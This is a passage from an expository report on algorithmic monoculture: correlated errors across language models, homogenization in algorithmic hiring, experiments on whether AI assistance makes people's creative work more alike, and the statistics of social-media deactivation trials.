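Systemic failures can be rare even when models have a high rate of agreement on errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet all 15 failed on only 1.6% of the questions. Having at least one correct model on the rest is of limited help to a user who doesn't know the answer, because someone has to work out which model to believe. A majority vote of the 15 was 84.3% accurate, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

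### When a case is hard for every system

Random guessing is a weak standard of comparison for multiple-choice tests because their writers often include a tempting wrong answer. Independence is also a weak standard because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 5% of cases are hard and three systems each fail 80% of them, while each fails about 6.3% of the rest. Each system then fails 10% of cases overall. Even if the systems' errors are independent within each kind of case, all three will fail together on 2.6% of all cases, which gives a homogenization ratio of 26. An auditor who found this ratio might wrongly blame a shared supplier.

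Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the kind of leaderboard data that Kim's team had used and allowed for difficulty. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which

probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly = Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

*θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the question is, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the sum into a probability. If models still agree more than this formula predicts, the excess is evidence of monoculture. Including difficulty shrank the correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

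This doesn't settle the matter, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the formula treats those questions as hard and the results don't show the monoculture. When the researchers estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models hardly seemed correlated, but the correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement.

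A newer study, Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), suggests that some excess agreement remains among recent models. They had 38 models, including GPT-5.6, answer every question in ten benchmarks five times. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each question's wrong answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs averaged about 0.14. The expected agreement depends on this estimate and on each model's overall error rate, so part of the 0.14 may still come from questions that are hard for every model.

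Evidence of difficulty that doesn't come from the models themselves would help more. In one of the facial-emotion datasets, ten people had labelled each image. All three services were more likely to fail when the labellers disagreed, but they also failed together on some images that nearly everyone had labelled the same way. In the skin-lesion data, on images that both dermatologists had diagnosed correctly, the two models failed together about as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Difficulty for humans thus explains some systemic failures, and in that small dataset it perhaps explains most of the shared failures beyond the independent rate.

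Auditors should also check the reference answers, since a wrong one makes every accurate system appear to fail. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 models' numerical estimates and flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing them barely changed the models' shared errors, so wrong reference answers were not the main cause of those errors.

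A systemic failure has the same consequences for the person concerned whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause. If three banks' voice systems all fail to understand a caller because the line is noisy, buying from different suppliers won't help. If they fail because all three learned from recordings without the caller's accent, adding recordings with that accent to the training data might help.

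### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Requests for a metaphor or a slogan have no correct answer, so auditors can measure how similar different models' answers are instead of recording failures. In the largest such study, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations, collecting 50 answers from each model to each request. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means they match.

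For each pair of models, the average similarity between their answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family returned exactly the same motto for a social media page. For 25 of the models, the team took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight models. If each model had its own distinctive way of answering, all 50 answers should come from one model.

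These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, independent answers would be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang's tests, so the effect is real but smaller than Jiang's figures suggest. Similarly, the count of eight models should be compared with the 22 or so that would appear among the 50 answers if the models were indistinguishable.

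Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the content of the metaphors. "Time is a river" appeared in 80.5% of the answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of those from the older models. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people make the comparison today. Schaeffer's group tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite some evidence from other creative tasks, a 2025 study in which Wenger and Kenett found that language models' responses were much more similar to one another than people's were.

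Similarity between two models' answers is also a poor predictor of whether they make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou found that excess agreement on errors was almost the same for the pairs of models whose open-ended answers differed most in meaning (0.139) as for the pairs whose answers differed least (0.141). A test of variety in a model's writing therefore can't replace a failure matrix, which measures shared mistakes and not the variety of ideas.

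### What happens to real job applicants

Unlike a benchmark question, which goes to every model, a job applicant is assessed only by the systems of the employers she applies to. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of such assessments from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The data cover 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A separate model for each job compared their play with that of current employees, then either recommended them or did not. Employers usually reject applicants who are not recommended.

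Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent, very roughly 3% (0.418⁴) would have been rejected for all four. Of those who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, but that is only about 21 of 522 people, and the margin of error runs from roughly 2.5% to 6%. For the 84% of applicants who used pymetrics once, we can't tell from the data whether they got the same result elsewhere.

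Very few of these applicants were assessed by the same model at two companies. The overlap more likely arose because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone in many applications.

To see whether ordinary hiring produces the same pattern, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what it would be if the companies had decided independently. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his co-authors deliberately made their applicants about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ in ability and experience. Human recruiters who agreed about who was qualified would also reject some real applicants everywhere, and the experiment doesn't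 measure how often that happens.

The hiring audit included a second test that is possible only with algorithms. The researchers took a random sample of applicants and had pymetrics score 939 of them with 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Every one of them was recommended by at least 52 models. But when the researchers limited the choice to jobs that similar applicants had sought, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every model below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

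Auditors can also miss harm by pooling data across positions. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from White people. These rates pass the usual US test for discrimination, which requires a group's selection rate to be at least four fifths of the most selected group's. But when Bommasani's team examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people.

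The pymetrics models predate the use of language models to read résumés. Kim and colleagues simulated that practice with 20 language models, 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If each firm had picked applicants at random instead, 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

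The result also changes when each firm has one vacancy and each person can take one job. A firm whose favourite goes elsewhere moves down its list, so about the same number of people find work however similar the lists are. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all, because each firm chooses from those who remain. In Kim's simulation, people who found jobs got ones they liked better when all firms used the same model, since the favourites had several offers to choose from. This objection is weaker against a system with a fixed pass mark, like pymetrics, because someone below the mark stays below it no matter whom other firms hire.

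Audits of language models in hiring still mostly measure bias in each model separately. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between generations of models. Only one of the 14 favoured names associated with White people. Each model's average bias doesn't show whether every model rejects the same applicant, but researchers could check this by giving all 14 the same applications and recording the decisions in a failure matrix.

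Auditors would need to rule out shared errors that come from the test itself. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that when nine models had to choose between two résumés, the format and order of presentation alone made one group's selection rate appear to be 0.39 times another's. If auditors use the same flawed format with every model, the models will seem to reject the same people.

### The data a hiring audit would need

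Above all, auditors need to link each applicant's results across employers, including employers that use different vendors. Pymetrics could supply linked records because it gave each applicant a single identifier, but privacy rules may prevent such linking elsewhere. Group averages are a poor substitute. In the 2022 experiments on census data, Bommasani and colleagues found clear homogenization among individuals but very little when they averaged over racial groups.

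The records should show where each person applied, what score the system gave and what the employer then did. The pymetrics data lacked the employers' decisions, so the auditors had to assume that a missing recommendation usually meant rejection. The records should also include the date and exact version of each model, because a provider can replace a model without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) detected such a change but lacked the records to explain it.

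To tell a wrongful rejection from a reasonable one, auditors need a measure of whether the applicant could do the job. For example, it is reasonable for every law firm to turn away a would-be lawyer who hasn't passed the bar exam. Bommasani and Bana's team had no such measure, and Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, notes that researchers have no large collection of résumés with a known correct ranking. Auditors could ask several experienced recruiters to separately assess a random sample of applicants, including those the software rejected. The recruiters' judgements would also show how much human decisions overlap, a comparison missing from the pymetrics study.

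Few outsiders can get this data. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, under an agreement that ended in December 2025. The auditors worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give researchers access to data, and Bommasani and colleagues urge legislators to consider a similar rule for hiring software.

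## Experiments on whether AI help makes people's work more alike

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that language models' ideas were less varied than people's in all five datasets it compared. But people who use a model can ignore, rewrite or combine its suggestions, so experimenters test directly whether AI help makes people's own work more alike. They randomly assign some people to write or brainstorm with AI and others to do it alone. Outside readers rate each piece individually, and the experimenters measure how similar the pieces in each group are to one another.

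### Measuring quality and variety separately

Most experimenters measure similarity with embeddings, the same lists of numbers that auditors use to compare models' answers. Each text's embedding defines an arrow, and texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

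This invented example uses two-dimensional embeddings, drawn as arrows, although real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Four people each write a story alone, then write another after seeing the same AI suggestion, whose arrow points at 45°. The suggestion raises each writer's rating by one point and turns their story's arrow halfway towards 45°.

| Writer | Alone: rating | Alone: direction | With AI: rating | With AI: direction |
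|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 4 | 0° | 5 | 22.5° |
| Goran | 5 | 30° | 6 | 37.5° |
| Hana | 5 | 60° | 6 | 52.5° |
| Ivan | 6 | 90° | 7 | 67.5° |

Everyone's story improves, but the average similarity of the six possible pairs rises from 0.60 to 0.89.

In this design, each group is a small population in which either everyone has the AI or nobody does. Comparing the groups therefore estimates the AI's total effect on variety, though usually only for people who never see each other's work.

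### Stories, toys and essays

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. In it, 293 people in the UK were asked to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, others could request up to five, and the rest wrote without AI. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to one idea raised ratings of novelty by 5.4% and of usefulness (which included how publishable the story seemed) by 3.7%. Access to five raised novelty by 8.1% and usefulness by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

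Doshi and Hauser then compared each story with the average of the others in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and by 0.72 with up to five. These increases are small, but the unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points. The assisted stories were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than unaided stories were, which suggests that writers stayed near the ideas they were given.

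Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma because each writer gains from using AI while the stories as a whole become less varied. Each evaluator read only six stories, two on each topic, and so had little chance to tire of repetition. In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), Doshi, Hauser and other researchers describe the same pattern in humorous caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

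Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, reanalysed experiments in which Lee and Chung asked people to think of gifts, toys and new uses for household items. In the original experiments, using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, raised the rated creativity of people's ideas by 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reproduced those gains from the original data.

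Meincke's team found that ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons, according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. When people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from people working without AI was different. The 45 comparisons come from only five experiments, so they are not 45 independent pieces of evidence. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that one of the five showed no clear drop in variety, perhaps because the task allowed little to begin with.

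A writing assistant can also make the writing of different groups of people more alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and email their boss to ask for leave. Some received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it.

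The researchers compared assisted essays from each country with unassisted essays from the other to see which group was moving towards the other's style. AI moved Indians' essays towards Americans' usual style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' essays towards Indians' usual style by 0.12. The researchers also trained a simple program to predict each writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unassisted essays to 83.5% on assisted ones, and from 82.9% to 60% on the emails alone. Since the email tasks weren't about food or festivals, the change probably involved style as well as subject matter.

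The suggestions had less effect on what people chose to write about. The AI always suggested Christmas first as the favourite festival, yet 14% of Indians who had AI help wrote about Christmas, compared with 12.5% of those who didn't. But Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI often described religious rituals, while those with AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

The statistical tests make these findings look more certain than they are. The main comparison treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations, but the essays come from only 118 people, so one unusual writer affects many pairs. Resampling people instead of pairs would give a more accurate margin of error.

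*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, estimates that AI help raises the creativity of people's work by 0.27 standard deviations and lowers its diversity by 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). The diversity estimate comes from six comparisons in four studies, including Doshi and Hauser's, and the results differed widely between studies.

### Whether the person or the AI supplies the idea

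In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested whether the loss of variety depends on what people use AI for. In March 2026, they had 644 people complete metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class and write a short explanation of each. One group worked alone, a second could use complete suggestions from GPT-4o, and a third thought of their own metaphors and received AI suggestions only for the explanations. About half the participants were not native English speakers.

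The table shows how similar the metaphors were to the average of the others in their group, so higher numbers mean less variety.

| Writers | No AI | AI suggests the metaphor | AI helps only with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers of English | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Variety fell when AI suggested the metaphors but barely changed when people thought of their own. Without AI, non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers', but this advantage almost disappeared when AI suggested the metaphors. However, this narrowing of the gap was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

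These results cover only the metaphors. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the embeddings, the texts of people who had used AI only to explain their own metaphors were also more alike than unaided texts. AI had made their wording more similar while leaving their ideas varied. An experimenter who embeds only whole texts can't tell whether AI made people's ideas more alike or only their wording.

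How much of the work people kept also mattered in an earlier experiment on stories. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), the genres of people's stories became more alike when AI did the creative work and people only confirmed it. Their average similarity score rose from 0.53 to about 0.59. The score did not rise significantly when people still took part in finding ideas and outlining.

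### When AI ideas add variety

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) found in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* that AI can increase the variety of ideas. They asked 844 volunteers to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre. Each person first ranked some examples. The comparison group ranked the six latest ideas from earlier participants, so ideas could pass from person to person along a chain of 20 people. In the other groups, the examples included a few or many ideas from GPT-3.5.

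People who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied set of ideas than the comparison group, but not more original ones. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every value in one group is higher than every value in the other, the effect on variety was 0.31 when the researchers labelled the AI ideas and 0.26 when they did not. Seeing only a few AI ideas had little or no effect. In the comparison group, ideas became more alike along the chain as people picked up on what others had written, but this did not happen when many of the examples came from AI.

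The meta-analysis uses this experiment to compare the creativity of people and AI but leaves it out of its diversity estimate, which therefore omits important contrary evidence.

Ashkinaze's result probably differs from Doshi and Hauser's because only Ashkinaze's comparison group saw other people's ideas. Doshi and Hauser's comparison group wrote without seeing any, so AI gave the other writers a shared influence they would otherwise have lacked. People in Ashkinaze's comparison group were already borrowing from one another, and AI brought in ideas from outside. Experimenters could test this explanation by giving some writers AI ideas, some other people's ideas, and some none.

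*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) studied networks in which stories develop over many rounds. Stories in AI-only networks were the most varied at first but became more alike. Mixed networks of people and AI began with about as much variety as human-only networks and ended with the most.

### After people stop using AI

Some of the similarity may remain when people go back to working without AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks over a week, and some of them used ChatGPT for five days. When those students worked without it on days 7 and 30, they were no longer more creative than the others, but their ideas were still more alike. Although the students produced 3,302 ideas, 61 people is a small sample.

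*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) likewise found that people's ideas can stay more alike after a language model has given them a strategy for thinking. These people may have kept using the strategy. Students who learned one brainstorming method from a teacher might also come up with more similar ideas, so experimenters would need to compare the two groups to show that the lasting effect is specific to AI.

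### Varied prompts, personas and models

Part of the similarity comes from how people use AI. Participants in the brainstorming experiments often gave ChatGPT similar prompts. Meincke's team recommends that people vary their prompts, start with their own ideas and try several models, according to Knowledge at Wharton. But individual users may not notice that their ideas resemble other people's. *Echoes in AI* (2025) cites a study in which each person's ideas were as varied with a language model as without one, while the ideas of the whole group were less varied.

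Developers could instead build variety into the product. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by offering writers plots from a set of 300 generated with ten AI personas. It concludes that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same set-up, not from generative AI itself. Offering more ideas from a single prompt does not seem to be enough, since in the original experiment similarity rose almost as much with five ideas as with one.

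However, personas are a poor replacement for varied people. Dong and Yakura had three models imitate each of their participants, using details such as age, education and native language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to human variety. Even when it wrote as non-native speakers in their own languages and then translated the results, its metaphors had a similarity score of 0.528, compared with 0.457 for people who used AI suggestions. Making the models' word choices more random had limited benefit. One model became more varied at the highest setting, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

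Mixing models should help to the extent that their suggestions differ. Dong and Yakura report each model's results separately, so we can't tell from them how varied a mixture would be. The audits of open-ended answers found considerable overlap between different companies' models, so a mixture may add less variety than the number of brands suggests.

### When less variety is a harm

Thousands of people can use the same phrases to ask for leave without harm, but similarity can hurt brainstorming, where a company may need only one idea that works. Suppose ten people produce ten different ideas, each with an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 65%. If AI raises each idea's chance to 15% but leaves the group with only three distinct ideas, the chance that at least one works falls to 39%. Each of the three would need about a 30% chance of working to bring the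 total back to 65%.

The ratings in Dong and Yakura's experiment suggest that AI also helps less with the best ideas. Among native speakers, AI suggestions raised metaphors' scores for novelty and surprise by 7.5 points out of 100 near the bottom of the range and by 4.5 near the top. Among non-native speakers, only the weakest metaphors' scores rose.

Researchers at the University of Southern California make the much broader claim, in a 2026 opinion paper, that more uniform thinking and writing could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt (reported by Grimmett in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*). Experiments on toys and metaphors can't establish this. A more direct test would be to give groups with and without AI a difficult problem and check whether the groups with less varied ideas solve it less often.

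The loss of detail about Diwali that Agarwal found could matter even if no one has a problem to solve. Researchers could judge how much it matters by asking Indian readers which descriptions they recognise as their own.

### From one model and one prompt to a population

Most of these experiments gave everyone the same model, and Doshi and Hauser also wrote the prompt. Outside the laboratory, people use several models. Suppose everyone uses AI, but two people's texts become more alike only if they use the same model. With five equally popular models, 20% of pairs would become more alike. If one model has 60% of users and four others have 10% each, 40% of pairs would (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²), and an experiment with one model would overstate the average rise in similarity by a factor of 2.5. The more the models' suggestions overlap, the smaller the overstatement.

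Agarwal and colleagues found that essays became more alike even when only one of the two writers had used AI. A calculation that counts only pairs in which both writers used AI would therefore miss part of the effect.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users. In most of these studies, a person writes with AI's help. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes a different, emerging arrangement in which AI does most of the work and a person contributes at some stage.

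Many of the models are also old. Even in March 2026, Dong and Yakura's participants received suggestions from a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models might offer more varied ideas. Axios' *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's. Newer models might also offer better ideas that people are more likely to accept unchanged. Experimenters could find out by letting some groups choose among current models, giving others a single assistant or none, and having the members of each group read one another's work for several weeks.

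## Social media experiments on individuals and on whole groups

Most social media experimenters pay scattered individuals to leave a platform, or change what they see on it, while everyone they know carries on as usual. Comparing these participants with people who stay gives the platform's direct effect. A few thousand departures from a platform as large as Facebook barely change *p*, the share of other people who use it, so these experiments can't measure the total effect, which depends on what would happen if the participants' friends left too.

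Leaving a platform on one's own can be worse or better than leaving it as a group. A teenager who leaves Snapchat on her own may miss the group chat where her friends plan the weekend. If they all left, they could plan it at school, so an experiment on individuals makes Snapchat look more valuable than it is. Someone who leaves Facebook on their own can still hear about a road closure from a neighbour who saw it there. If the neighbour left too, both might miss it, so the same kind of experiment makes Facebook look less valuable than it is.

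Effects on other people can also be larger than the direct effect. During the 2010 US congressional elections, researchers ran a randomised test on 61 million Facebook users of messages encouraging people to vote, and matched 6 million of the users to public voting records. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and led another 280,000 to vote through its effect on their friends. A study of the direct effect alone would have found 18% of the total. The researchers found the rest by comparing friends of people who received the message with friends of people who did not. This method can detect influence that passes between close friends, as it did here, but it would miss a change that affects a whole school at once, such as pupils no longer meeting after lessons because most of them are online.

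### The 2020 US election studies

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to run several large experiments on individual users. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), the researchers cut by about a third the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources. These users saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. But the change had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

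Another experiment tested the ranking algorithm itself. The researchers behind *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) gave some users of Facebook and Instagram a feed that simply put the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. A third experiment reduced the number of reshared posts. None of the three changes altered people's political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

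The fall in time spent is good evidence that algorithmic ranking holds people's attention for longer, but not that people would prefer to spend less time on the platform. The results on attitudes are harder to extend to a whole platform, because the participants' friends, and the news outlets and campaigns they followed, were still writing for an audience with the usual ranking. If Facebook put the newest posts first for everyone, outlets might post more often to stay near the top, and people would see different content from what the participants saw.

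Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of these users $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. They offered the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so that everyone went through the same process of leaving. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

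Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.016) but not after a correction for the many other outcomes the team tested (*p* = 0.14). Both effects are small, equivalent on average to 3.8% of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, according to a review that Allcott's team cites.

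Some people accepted the $150 offer but later returned to the platform. On a typical day, 15–20% of the $150 group used it, compared with about 90% of the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the difference in mood by the difference in use. For Facebook, dividing a mood difference of about 0.052 by a use difference of 0.87 gives the 0.060.

Participants who left Facebook or Instagram spent most of the freed time on other apps. Leaving Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but cut total app use by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps. The experiment therefore compares using Instagram with spending slightly more time on TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, and can't show what would happen if people used all these apps less. It also doesn't isolate the effect of algorithmic ranking, since people who deactivate also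 lose access to their friends' posts and any groups they belong to.

The effects may be larger for some people. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations, and leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger people. The team had not planned these comparisons, so they are better treated as hypotheses for other trials to test.

Between 2008 and 2022, a measure of distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect of leaving Instagram in that age group is about 17% as large, but Allcott and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean Instagram caused 17% of the decline in mental health. Their participants left for five weeks while everyone else stayed, and the effect of a whole population adopting Instagram over 15 years could be quite different.

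Fewer than 1% of the people whom Meta invited took part, and those who did were more liberal and politically active than the average user. The researchers weighted the results to correct for these differences, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured ones. Still, other experiments found effects in the same direction. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, people who left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections reported better wellbeing and used it much less afterwards. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which reports an experiment during the 2022 French election, pools the studies of leaving Facebook and estimates an improvement in wellbeing of 0.05 standard deviations.

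### How many people a trial needs

The rule of thumb for sample size follows from the standard error. Suppose each arm of a trial (the people who receive one of the treatments) has *n* people, and the outcome is in standard deviations. The difference between the two arms' averages then has a standard error of √(2/*n*). To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect *d* must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance and 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for *n* gives

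*n* = 2 × 2.8² ÷ *d*² ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.06 therefore takes about 4,400 people per arm, and detecting an effect a third that size, 0.02, takes 40,000, or nine times as many.

Even the Facebook experiment, whose 95% confidence interval ran from roughly 0.03 to 0.09, had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.02. The seven earlier experiments that Allcott and colleagues reviewed were far too small to detect an effect of that size, since the largest had 1,955 participants.

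An effect of 0.02 standard deviations would hardly matter to one person, but it can matter across a population. Suppose that distress follows a normal distribution, and people need treatment if they are at least two standard deviations worse than the current average. About 2.28% of people do. If a product makes everyone worse by 0.02 standard deviations, the share rises to 2.39%, which is about 110,000 more people in a population of 100 million.

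To include spillovers, researchers can assign whole groups, such as school year groups, in a cluster-randomised trial. But people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes. Pupils in one year group share teachers, exams and quarrels, so the hundredth pupil adds less information than the first. Researchers have to multiply the sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people in each group, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between groups. If *ρ* is 0, pupils in the same year group are no more alike than pupils in different year groups, and the sample size stays the same. If *ρ* is 1, everyone in a group has the same outcome, and the whole group counts as one person.

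The table shows how many people each arm needs when researchers assign individuals and when they assign whole year groups of 125 pupils. The values of *ρ* are illustrative.

| Effect (standard deviations) | Individuals | Year groups, *ρ* = 0.01 | Year groups, *ρ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 220 | 490 | 1,580 |
| 0.06 | 4,400 | 10,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 89,600 | 288,000 |

Recruiting more pupils in each year group soon stops helping. A group of any size provides no more information than 1/*ρ* independent people, which is 100 people if *ρ* is 0.01 and 20 if it is 0.05. Researchers need more groups, and each extra group may mean persuading another school to take part.

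These numbers are based on the assumption that the effect is the same size in both kinds of trial. If most of a platform's harm comes from spillovers, removing it from a whole group could have a much larger effect than removing it from one person, and a smaller trial would be enough to detect that effect.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied the total effect without removing a platform from anyone. They asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, alone or with their peers. The main results come from 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users, and some students who used neither app or only one.

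The researchers first measured how much money each student would want for leaving the platform on her own. She made a series of choices between keeping her account and giving it up for a certain sum, until the researchers had narrowed her price to a $20 range. A computer would then draw an offer at random. If the offer was higher than her price and the researchers selected her for the study, she would leave and receive the full offer. This gave her a reason to answer honestly. If her true price was $50, asking for $80 wouldn't raise the offer, and she would miss out if the computer drew $60.

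After the researchers had asked all the other participants at their university to leave the platform in exchange for money, the students said how much they would need to be paid to leave too. Each student still decided individually, but fewer of their peers would be on the platform.

Finally, the students chose whether all the participants at their university, themselves included, would leave the platform or stay on it. The researchers promised to pay each of the other students just enough to make up for leaving, so that nobody had to worry about making others worse off. They then asked each student who wanted everyone to leave whether she would still choose that if she could receive money for everyone staying. The amount she was willing to give up is what she would pay for a month without the platform on campus.

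Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these average prices for users:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Leaving after peers have been asked to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

(Some summaries quote slightly different figures from Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 draft, such as $59 and $28 for TikTok.)

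Someone who looked only at the first row would conclude that both platforms make their users better off. The third row points to the opposite conclusion because it compares the present with a different alternative. When a student prices leaving alone, she imagines being off TikTok while her friends are still on it. When she prices everyone leaving, she imagines a campus where nobody is on it. If *Y*(*z*, *p*) is the money value that she puts on a situation, with *z* equal to 1 if she uses the platform and 0 if she doesn't, the two prices are related as follows:

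*Y*(1, *p*) − *Y*(0, 0) = [*Y*(1, *p*) − *Y*(0, *p*)] + [*Y*(0, *p*) − *Y*(0, 0)]

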